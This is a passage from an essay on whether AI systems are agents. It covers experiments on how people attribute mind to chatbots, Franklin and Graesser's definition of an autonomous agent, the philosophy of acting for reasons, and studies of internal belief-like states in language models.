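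Milder changes of wording have had less effect. Stone varied whether a news story used human or computational metaphors for language models, and found no difference in the mental capacities people attributed to them. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, 46 people read either that a Replika companion had a mind or that it did not, then talked to it for 15 minutes. Ratings of its agency rose slightly more in the group told that it had a mind (d = 0.25), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. A video that openly presents a model as having intentions apparently has more effect than a metaphor or a short paragraph, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

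The largest effects come from experiments on a fictional AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people about an invented artificial assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on, acted independently and had switched its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat. Others read that it could do none of these things. The first group rated its autonomy at 74.74 out of 100 and the second at 11.58 (d = 3.20). This difference mostly shows that participants had read the text. Corion has no properties beyond its description, so they were right to base their ratings on it.

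In the next experiment, the descriptions covered only sensing, processing information, feelings and moods. Some participants read that a cool breeze had given Corion intense pleasure, others that Corion had felt nothing. Those who read about the pleasure inferred that Corion was also more self-directed, rating its *autonomy* about 37 points higher (d = 1.64) on questions such as whether it could control itself and decide its own goals.

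In the last two experiments, all participants read about both autonomy and sentience. The description of feelings still raised perceived autonomy, but the published statistics imply an effect size (d) of only about 0.4. People seem to infer a system's agency from its apparent feelings mainly when they have no better evidence. Most users of a real chatbot are in that position, since they see fluent and often warm replies but know little about how the system pursues a goal.

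### Perceived agency and trust

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people how capable they thought a language model was of consciousness and various other mental states. The participants then made decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. They were much more likely to take the advice if they attributed more intelligence to the model, including reasoning and planning (the agency-like side of mind perception), but less likely to if they attributed more capacity for experience to it.

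This correlation may have another cause. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT for a year has reason both to rate its reasoning highly and to take its advice. Chen and colleagues' second experiment suggests that raising the ratings is not enough to change behaviour. The companion video again raised them, but its viewers gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who had watched no video. Perhaps the higher ratings for emotion offset the effect of the higher ratings for intelligence, as Colombatto and colleagues' results would predict. In the first experiment, viewers of the companion video also reported less trust in the models' output than viewers of the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

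### What shifting ratings can show about a system

Chen and colleagues' groups rated the same language models in the same month, but their average ratings differed, at 5.00 and 4.47. At least one average must therefore be wrong as a measure of the models' cognitive capacities, and the ratings alone are not enough to determine which.

A shift in the ratings is not in itself a sign of error, because opinions ought to change when people learn something. A chess coach who watches a newcomer play and then thinks better of the newcomer's planning has not made a mistake, even though the player has not changed. A shift is reasonable if its cause is evidence about the capacity being rated. A chess game is good evidence about planning. Three replies from ChatGPT are some evidence of its command of language, but little evidence of whether it can work towards a goal over many steps or restrain itself.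 A video that presents the models as companions is weaker evidence still, because it shows them doing nothing new.

Changes over time also give reason to doubt that these ratings measure the models' own abilities. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings of the five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of the other five barely changed. Language models became more capable over those nine months, so a measure of their abilities should not have fallen. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. This is plausible, though the researchers also screened the two samples differently.

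People consistently attributed more agency or cognition than feeling to AI in Ladak and colleagues' survey and in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, and no video came close to reversing that order. But this consistency does not mean the ratings measure agency. People can agree because they share an assumption, or because they all read the same two sentences about a system they have never used. So ChatGPT's rating below the chicken does not show that it plans worse than a chicken.

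To find out whether the library's coding agent can plan a repair, the town council would have to test it on faults, preferably including some that take several dependent steps to fix, rather than survey readers.

The people who rated ChatGPT and Corion did not have to predict what either would do next, so their ratings would not establish agency even if, as a follower of Dennett might say, agency is just whatever a successful interpreter attributes.

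## Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent

Franklin and Graesser wrote their 1996 definition to answer a question they often heard. When they told people that they worked on autonomous agents, people usually replied that agents sounded just like computer programs and asked what the difference was. The definition sets conditions that a system must meet instead of recording opinions about the system.

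Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the leading textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. In software, strings of bits can serve as both perceptions and actions. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this definition doesn't distinguish agents from other programs. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, and if taking input counts as sensing and giving output as acting, then every program is an agent.

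Russell and Norvig accepted this because they wanted to design agents that do their job well and regarded the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems". They applied it to a clock, which perceives nothing and is therefore a "degenerate" agent, and to the square-root function on a calculator, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, they conceded that describing a calculator this way "would hardly aid our understanding" of it. But a definition that covers calculators does not explain how an agent differs from a program.

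### What the rival definitions add

Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions of an agent from universities and companies. They suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was true of their own. They tested several of the definitions against a payroll program, which nobody would naturally call an agent.

Pattie Maes of MIT required an autonomous agent to act in a complex, changing environment to achieve the goals or tasks for which it was designed. Franklin and Graesser couldn't tell whether this excluded the payroll program. Researchers at Apple required persistence, to distinguish an agent from a subroutine, and wrote of agents having "their own agendas", a phrase that Franklin and Graesser's definition echoes. IBM required an agent to work for a user or another program with "some degree of independence". Franklin and Graesser asked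 whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day each month.

Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford defined intelligent agents as continuously perceiving, acting and reasoning, where reasoning includes solving problems and deciding what to do. Of the ten definitions, hers is the closest to "think, plan and act". Franklin and Graesser noted that her design allows reflexes as well as planned actions if "reasoning" has a broad enough meaning.

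Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey that shares its title with Russell and Norvig's chapter, listed four properties:

- autonomy, or operating without direct intervention and having some control over one's own actions and internal state
- social ability, or communicating with other agents in some kind of shared language
- reactivity, or responding in good time to changes in the environment
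- pro-activeness, or taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

Wooldridge and Jennings called these four properties the weak notion of agency. On the stronger notion, common in AI research, an agent is also a system that researchers describe or build using concepts normally reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term if its meaning wasn't discussed. Franklin and Graesser still wondered whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive language for communicating would count as an agent under the four properties.

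### The definition clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser began with things they were confident were agents: people, most other animals, some mobile robots, programs that run inside operating systems or databases, and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research. They then looked for what these have in common and arrived at a definition with six clauses.

An agent has to be *situated in an environment and part of it*. The environment can be a building, a file system or a simulated world, so few things fail this condition. An algorithm printed in a textbook fails it because it isn't running anywhere. The condition also makes agency relative to an environment. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which can be an agent in a lit room but is not one in a dark room, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

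An agent has to *sense* its environment. The robot in the dark may still be able to turn its wheels, but it senses nothing, so it is not an agent there. A clock also senses nothing, so this requirement excludes it, although Russell and Norvig counted it as an agent. An agent also has to *act* on its environment, which excludes a rain gauge. Franklin and Graesser mention the sea squirt, which acts during only part of its life and so is presumably an agent for only that part.

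Franklin and Graesser accept that the payroll program senses and acts, on a generous reading of those words, but they exclude it on two other grounds. An agent acts *over time*, whereas the payroll program runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An agent also acts *so as to affect what it senses in the future*, but the wages the program calculates would not normally change its later input. They argue that most ordinary programs fail at least one of these two tests.

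A program's task does not determine whether it is an agent, as two kinds of spell checker illustrate. A word processor add-on that checks a document when the user asks is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser think that a spell checker that monitors the user's typing and corrects mistakes on the fly might well be an agent. It keeps running, and its corrections change the text that it continues to read.

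The feedback clause is harder to apply than these cases suggest. The town library's fines program takes in return dates and puts out charges, much as a payroll program takes in hours and puts out wages. But a library charges fines so that readers will bring books back on time, and if the fines work, the program's output changes the dates it later receives. If the program also ran all day instead of once per return, it would be hard to say why a thermostat is an agent and the fines program is not. The word "normally" in Franklin and Graesser's verdict on the payroll program therefore matters a great deal, because whether a program meets the clause depends on how far one traces the effects of its output.

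The remaining clause requires an agent to act *in pursuit of its own agenda*. The agenda may be drives that evolved, as in animals, or goals that a designer built in, as in software. Franklin and Graesser add no other requirement for autonomy, because they hold that anything pursuing its own agenda is acting autonomously. They test this on an imaginary agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. Consulting George and then obeying him both serve that drive, so the agent is acting on its own agenda, but they place it on the "fuzzy boundary" of the concept.

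If total obedience can count as an agenda of one's own, it is hard to think of a system that passes the other five tests and fails this one. People disagree about whether built-in goals count as a system's own, and Russell and Norvig used a stricter standard, under which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They held that an agent that looks up every response in a table supplied by its designer has no autonomy, even though it perceives and responds. By the same standard, a thermostat with a fixed rule would have no autonomy either.

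### Agents that neither think nor plan

Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat satisfies every clause of their definition. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. It does this for as long as it is connected, in pursuit of a goal its designer built in. They say a bacterium qualifies too. "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes," they write, and regard this as a risk of any definition.

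Franklin and Graesser's definition includes the thermostat deliberately. They state that an agent can be purely reactive, acting without consulting any internal model of its environment. They also describe a classification by the computer scientist Jose Brustoloni, in which regulation agents react to each input and always have a response, planning agents plan, and adaptive agents both plan and learn. Thermostats are regulation agents. Under this definition, only some agents plan or do the reasoning that Hayes-Roth required.

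The 1996 definition therefore supports only the "act" in "think, plan and act". Thinking and planning do not by themselves make a system an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense. Suppose a delivery firm has a program that compares thousands of routes each morning, prints the best one and stops. The program plans, but it fails the same two tests as the payroll program. Bent's minimum requirements for an agent, by contrast, include pursuing goals through planning and execution in several steps, which excludes purely reactive systems.

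Many people would say that a definition is wrong if it counts a thermostat as an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, had already raised a similar objection to defining agency as autonomous rational action, since even a transistor would qualify. Others accept that thermostats are agents. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* lists them as agents, along with worms, companies and countries. Course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), *COMP310 Chapter 2*, describe the thermostat as an uninteresting agent because its decisions are trivial.

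Thermostats meet Franklin and Graesser's six conditions, as do people and dogs. This doesn't undermine the definition's original purpose, which was to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, because a simple thermostat isn't a program. Franklin and Graesser also say that the class of agents is too large to be useful until researchers narrow it. The thermostat is a problem for people who use the definition for something else, such as showing that an AI system has a significant kind of agency.

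A definition of an agent that excludes thermostats may also exclude better candidates. Wooldridge and Jennings considered the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's suggestion that AI researchers often reserve "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps reason explicitly. This would exclude thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressive tasks without symbolic representations or explicit reasoning. Franklin and Graesser included one of these robots, Herbert, among the clear cases from which they started.

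*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* draws the line elsewhere, by requiring a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes and to change its behaviour when that relationship changes. If an electrician wires a thermostat wrongly, so that "on" starts the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep calling for "on" as the room gets colder. A person at the same switch would soon notice and turn it off. This is a better place for the line because it identifies something the thermostat cannot do, and it does not require any particular kind of machinery inside the system.

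### Kinds of agent

Franklin and Graesser expected others to add conditions to their definition, so they list nine properties that could be used. They say every autonomous agent has the first four: it responds to changes in good time, controls its own actions, is goal-oriented and runs continuously. The other five are optional. A communicative agent exchanges messages with other agents, perhaps including people. A learning agent changes its behaviour based on experience. A mobile agent can move itself from one machine to another, and a flexible agent does not follow a script. An agent with character has a believable personality and emotional state.

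Each combination of optional properties defines a subclass, giving 32 in all. Franklin and Graesser compare this to how mathematicians define a broad class of spaces and then study narrower classes by adding one property at a time. Rival definitions also fit within the scheme. Wooldridge and Jennings's agent becomes a communicative agent and Hayes-Roth's becomes a reasoning agent. Researchers can speak of mobile, learning or planning agents without disagreeing about what an agent is.

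"Goal-oriented", one of the four compulsory properties, fits the thermostat badly. The list explains it as not simply acting in response to the environment, but a thermostat only responds to the temperature. This explanation closely follows Wooldridge and Jennings's account of pro-activeness, which they meant to require initiative, whereas Franklin and Graesser's definition requires only an agenda. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only if "goal-oriented" means having a goal rather than taking the initiative.

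Franklin and Graesser also sketch a taxonomy of agents, like the ones biologists use for organisms. It first divides agents into biological, robotic and computational agents, then divides computational agents into artificial-life agents and software agents. The software agents are task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses. Since the taxonomy includes viruses, an agent in this sense need not be useful to the person whose computer it runs on.

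### Agents inside agents, and groups of agents

The definition can apply to the parts of a system as well as to the whole. Franklin and Graesser's example is Sumpy, a program that maintains the files on a Unix computer. It has four parts. Wanderer moves around the file system, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up copies them, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part runs continuously, issues its own commands to get information and make changes, and has a simple agenda. Franklin and Graesser therefore count all four as subagents, and Sumpy as both an agent and a multiagent system.

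Some of these parts can suppress what others do. Franklin and Graesser still consider Wanderer autonomous, even though Compressor can stop it, because any environment can limit what an agent does. Prisoners and people riding in elevators, for example, remain autonomous even though they cannot go where they like. But Franklin and Graesser do not treat every component as an agent. In some layered designs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest layer acts, so no single layer is likely to qualify.

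A group of agents need not be an agent either. Suppose several people's scheduling agents work together to arrange a meeting. They share a goal and the group behaves intelligently, but they disperse once they have settled on a time and may never form the same group again. Because the group doesn't persist, Franklin and Graesser call it a society of agents. They add that one could treat all the scheduling agents at a site as a single lasting agent, but only by greatly stretching the notions of sensing, acting and having an agenda. A developer who runs several coding loops together on one job faces the same choice between treating them as a society and treating them as a single agent.

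At this point Franklin and Graesser fall back on Russell and Norvig's view that a description should be judged by its usefulness rather than its truth. But if usefulness decides how to classify the schedulers, an engineer who finds it useful to call a payroll program an agent could appeal to the same principle.

### The objection from undefined terms

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition alongside several others and object that many such definitions "rely on additional undefined terms", including sensing, action and goal. Action is the most problematic of these terms, because knowing what makes something an action includes knowing most of what makes something an agent. The three writers try to avoid this circularity by defining an agent as a self-maintaining system that regulates its exchange with its surroundings.

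One of their examples is the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. The tremor originates in the person's own body and changes what the person feels and sees next, but nobody would say that the person is doing it. Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes the tremor only for a reader who already knows that it is not an act in pursuit of an agenda.

In 1994, Wooldridge and Jennings called action a "slippery" notion, using an example from the philosopher John Searle. Pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing Archduke Ferdinand and starting the First World War all seem to be valid descriptions of what Gavrilo Princip did in 1914. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that analysing agency in terms of action was unlikely to work.

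Franklin and Graesser had raised this difficulty against Russell and Norvig, writing that a useful contrast between agents and programs would require restricting what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting. Their own definition does not restrict these terms but adds further clauses. This is enough to exclude the payroll program, which fails the requirements of persistence and feedback however loosely one uses "sense" and "act".

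Franklin and Graesser also began to define "sense" and "act", in a section on how to describe an agent mathematically. Let *X* be the set of an environment's possible states, and let *T* be the rule that turns its state at one moment into its state at the next. With a single agent, *T* combines *A*, the changes that the agent makes, with *P*, all other changes. The agent senses a projection of the current state, which includes only some of the quantities that make up that state. Acting is influencing how the state changes.

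A room is at 18°C, and its thermostat is set to 20°C. The room's full state includes its humidity and the position of every chair, but the thermostat measures only the temperature. It switches on the heating, which adds one degree over the next ten minutes (*A*), while heat loss through the walls removes half a degree (*P*). The next reading is therefore 18.5°C.

These accounts of sensing and acting do not presuppose agency, so they are not circular, but they are extremely permissive. A stone lying in the sun is sensitive to heat, and it changes its surroundings by warming the ground beneath it, which in turn affects how quickly the stone cools. Only the agenda clause keeps the stone from being an agent. Franklin and Graesser explain agendas in terms of drives, which are built-in preferences that an agent's specific goals serve. They add that some drives have no explicit representation inside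 the agent, so an observer has to infer them from how its parts work together. They describe drives as primitive motivators, but this is close to restating that the agent has an agenda. The objection from undefined terms therefore applies most strongly to the words "its own agenda".

Franklin and Graesser had already responded to complaints of this general kind in their 1996 paper. They hold that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, and only because such concepts are free of content. Concepts that apply to the real world are fuzzy, so a definition of "agent" in the mathematical style "must fail around the edges". This is a fair reply to a borderline case, such as the agent who obeys George. It does not answer Barandiaran and colleagues, because the tremor is clearly not an action, and the definition does not explain why.

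Newer definitions have the same weakness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which repeats the objection, observes that recent definitions of AI agents mainly add the ability to break a complex task into subtasks and carry them out with little supervision. This addition specifies more of what an agent should be able to do, but carrying out a subtask is itself a kind of action.

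## Whether language models think in the sense agency requires

Franklin and Graesser's definition does not explain why a Parkinson's tremor is not an action. Most philosophers of action would say it is not one because the person has no reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Action* traces the usual way of posing the problem to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what remains if one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it. The traditional answer is something mental, such as a desire or an intention, which would mean that only something that can think can act.

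"Thinking" in this sense means having beliefs, desires and intentions that guide what one does. It does not require inner speech or concentration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Agency* calls the resulting view of agency the standard conception. On this view, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and people typically act intentionally when they act for a reason.

### Acting for a reason

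The standard conception comes mainly from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In one of Davidson's examples, a person flips a switch to turn on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions. The person flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but alerted the burglar unintentionally. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same movement is intentional when described as flipping the switch. A tremor is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description.

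Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", understood as a request for a reason, applies to it. In her example, a man moves his arms up and down to work a pump, works the pump to send poisoned water to a house, and sends the water to kill the people inside and so bring about world peace. If he were asked why he was pumping water and replied that he hadn't realised he was, he would not be pumping it intentionally.

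Davidson added that reasons cause actions. On his account, a reason is a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will achieve it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a cream soda and believes he could get one there. That would make equally good sense of the visit, but it isn't why he went. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go. Many later philosophers add intentions, which settle what to do and hold plans together, but they mostly keep the idea that mental states cause the action.

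Some philosophers explain, without appealing to causes, which of several reasons a person acts for. On their account, Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, and not because it is delicious, if she would have eaten it even without the taste but not without the health benefits. On both this view and the causal one, the reason for which someone acts makes a difference to what they do.

Davidson himself showed that making a difference is not enough. In one of his cases, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. In another case, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim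 to death. Although the man fired intentionally, few people would say that he killed the victim intentionally.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and they have not agreed on how to rule them out. One influential proposal is that the mental state must keep guiding the movement. Someone letting go of the rope on purpose would adjust if it turned out to be sticky, but the nervous climber's hands would not. To show that a language model acts on a belief, researchers would therefore need to find an inner state that resembles a belief and guides the output as circumstances change, not just one that affects the output.

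Researchers have looked for beliefs and desires in language models in three ways. Some ask whether attributing such states to a model predicts its behaviour, others look for internal states that function as beliefs, and still others ask whether the model can reflect on its own reasons.

### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) explains Dennett's intentional stance by comparing it with two other ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's starting state. The design stance uses the system's purpose, which is how most people understand a thermostat. The intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the system, and observers need it when the other two fail to make sense of the behaviour. For example, anyone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket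 when the opera puts on his *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain.

Dennett and Davidson were both interpretationists. They held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett as saying that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it acts rationally on them.

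*AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then had many conversations, and the party gradually took shape. Little besides the goal connects the conversations or explains the party. Similarly, an onlooker will correctly predict the second edit by the library's coding agent if they assume that it wants the tests to pass and knows from the error message why one failed.

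Other behaviour fits this picture badly. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may change their output because of irrelevant features of the prompt. He would attribute agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly across many kinds of environment to achieve coherent goals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, found some evidence of beliefs and desires in how models behave in games, but judged the data inconclusive. Both assessments concern models from 2024 or earlier. A coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls to fulfil one request gives an interpreter much more behaviour to assess.

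A model's use of language may also be evidence that it thinks. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that language models are like photocopiers, which pass on meaning from human texts without creating any. They defend this view for much of what models write, but find that new names for new things pose a problem for it. If the coding agent writes a new function and names it, no earlier text used that name for that function, so the name cannot have inherited its reference. They suggest that the model may have beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, a view an interpretationist could accept because these states would explain the model's behaviour.

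Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also hold that literal meaning depends on certain intentions, but they argue that the models' outputs mean nothing because language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Most readers will find it easier to believe that the model has some minimal kind of intention than that the new function's name refers to nothing. A third possibility is that the name gets its reference from the programmers who go on to use it.

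Whether successful predictions show that a system has beliefs depends on what beliefs are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, which is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark about believers. Realists hold that attributing beliefs to a system is correct only if it has internal states with the right contents. Wong partly agrees with them, arguing that people would stop attributing agency to a system if they found nothing inside it that could support the attribution. If a chatbot merely looked up each reply in an enormous table, its conversation might make perfect sense in terms of beliefs, but many people would stop attributing beliefs to it once they saw the table.

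In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to postpone this dispute by attributing "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models. He means that people can interpret the models' behaviour as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not the models really have any. In his view, these states belong to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

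### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Realists need evidence about a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of what makes such a state represent something. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about the thing, be caused by it, share its structure or have the function of tracking it. They note that language models could meet all these requirements and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires.

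There is good evidence that models represent things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected the model's behaviour. The review warns, however, that researchers can often extract information from a model that the model doesn't use.

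In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined how such states form and what effects they have in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. Each question had two competing answers. For example, they might tell the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it what the capital is. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

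A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. To learn what a list represents, the researchers inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned an answer, such as Paris, they counted the list as containing that answer. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of lists containing it, across the layers and tokens examined.

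Suppose the researchers examine 20 layers at 100 tokens, which gives 2,000 lists. If 1,000 contain Paris and 400 contain New York, the scores are 0.50 and 0.20, and the difference is 0.30 in favour of Paris. The table gives the median difference over 300 factual questions, with the false answer's score subtracted from the true answer's, so a positive number favours the true answer.

| What the researchers added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
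|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

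An encyclopedia sensibly moved the scores more than a Reddit post did. But even the Reddit post turned Gemma's median towards the false answer, so the response to evidence was not especially rational. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when the models had to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen".

To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers took a list that contained the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the model's internal state during the reasoning. They did this for 100 examples of each task. They counted the intervention as a success if it shifted the balance of probability between the two answers in the intended direction, even if the final answer did not change. It succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting, compared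 with the 50% expected by chance.

Besides showing that the information is present, these results show that the model's internal states change with the evidence and influence what it writes, as beliefs do. But calling these states beliefs in Davidson's sense requires more. Representing Paris is not the same as believing that Paris is the capital of France. A person told to treat the user as authoritative might think constantly about New York, and answer "New York", without believing that the answer is correct. The measure cannot distinguish belief from readiness to give an answer, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues deliberately define beliefs by their effect on behaviour, not by what the model takes to be true.

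The other missing step is evidence of desire. On Davidson's account, a reason consists of a belief and a desire. The experiment did not measure desires, so its results support at most the presence of beliefs.

### Reflection and written reasoning

People can also step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this distinguishes persons from other agents, because only persons have desires about their own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. On this view agency does not require reflection, since a cat stalking a bird is acting whether or not it can assess its own motives. Anscombe requires less reflection of agents than Frankfurt requires of persons, but she holds that agents must know what they are doing and be able to say why.

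Ward reviews some evidence that models have knowledge of themselves. When researchers trained models to make risky decisions, the models could describe this tendency even though the training data never mentioned it. But as of January 2025, Ward knew of no evaluation of whether a model could assess its own aims and change them as a result.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested a simpler ability, reporting an internal state. They sorted belief-dominance scores into low, middle and high, and gave each model 30 questions labelled with the correct category. They said the labels represented "brain activation", without explaining further, and asked the model to label at least 810 more questions. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was correct 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%. On pronouns, Gemma was correct 39% to 43% of the time, but Llama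 did no better than chance.

A model could produce such results from patterns in the questions. To rule this out, the researchers left the text unchanged and added an internal state containing the false answer. Gemma then labelled 47% of factual questions "high" for the false answer, up from 17%. This shows that the labels depend on the model's internal state, but not that the model is monitoring its beliefs. The added state might have affected the labels much as an extra mention of New York in the prompt would. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say it is still unclear how models might use such monitoring to revise their beliefs.

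Anscombe's question seems easier to put to a model, because it can generate an answer. If the librarian asks why the agent changed the comparison, the agent will probably write that the old one charged readers on the due date. But it is hard to know whether this explanation describes what produced the edit. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoided relying on models' own reports, which often reflect patterns of language instead of real introspection.

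Written reasoning can influence the answer because it is part of the input from which the model writes its conclusion. But the model may make little use of that text, or be influenced by something the text leaves out. The asparagus example suggests testing this by changing a stated reason and seeing whether the answer changes. According to Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, recent research on written reasoning has largely relied on disruptive interventions of this kind, either to find the steps that matter or to check whether the reasoning is faithful to the underlying process. They tracked the model's internal states throughout the reasoning but left comparing those states with the written text for future work.

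*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports recent findings that writing out reasoning steps sometimes makes a model perform worse. One interpretation is that the steps come from a noisy process that depends partly on probability and memory. This is a reason not to take a model's explanation at face value, but it doesn't show that the model had no reason for its answer. People misreport their motives too. If a man goes to the barber for a haircut and later says he went for the soda, he still had a reason for going.

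### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. His first premise is that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the ability to answer for one's actions, justify them or disown them. A liar can do this, but someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure cannot, because the movement expressed no commitment.

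The next premise is that commitment requires both the ability to regard an action as one's own and "intrinsic intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness, the way a belief or desire is about something, and does not refer here to doing something on purpose. A person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that is about the dog and means something to the thinker. A thermometer showing 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, which Keshet calls derived intentionality. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with the wrong reading is only malfunctioning.

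Keshet then identifies this kind of agency with free will in the sense that matters for responsibility. Freedom in this sense requires acting for reasons and treating the action as one's own, but it does not require unpredictability.

The premise about language models is the most controversial. Keshet argues that these models have only derived intentionality and cannot attribute actions to themselves. They learn statistical relations between tokens, without the contact with the world that would give the tokens meaning. Models that also process images or sound often rely too heavily on text, which Keshet takes as a sign that their contact with the world is still limited. The same prompt can produce different replies because the software samples each token at random from the model's probabilities, but this random variation is not choice. Keshet also denies that models choose when they generate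 several lines of reasoning and select one, because they typically select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising any reason as a reason.

Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this does not rule out choice. Software can instead take the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. Anyone who thinks a model chooses would locate the choice in the computation that makes one answer more probable than another. In the experiment with competing answers, a source's credibility affected that computation, which is at least a crude response to reasons.

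Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that developers use sampling only after training and that the training objective rewards only the prediction of text, which is true of the initial training. But Ward notes that developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and is adjusted according to how well they score. The result is still a statistical mechanism, but one trained partly on the consequences of its own output.

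A functionalist would object that mental states are defined by what they do. On this view, a belief is any state that responds to evidence, combines with desires and guides behaviour, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a human's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply works better against behaviourism than against functionalism, because functionalists also care about the causes and effects of states inside the system. They could deny that a giant lookup table thinks and still accept that a model with the right internal organisation does. Keshet's general argument cannot settle whether any current model has that organisation, which is an empirical question.

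An interpretationist would deny that there is any further fact about whether a belief is meaningful "for the system". Keshet answers that the intentional stance is only a tool for prediction and doesn't show whether a system really has beliefs. But this answer assumes the realist view of belief that interpretationists reject, so neither side gives the other a reason to change its mind.

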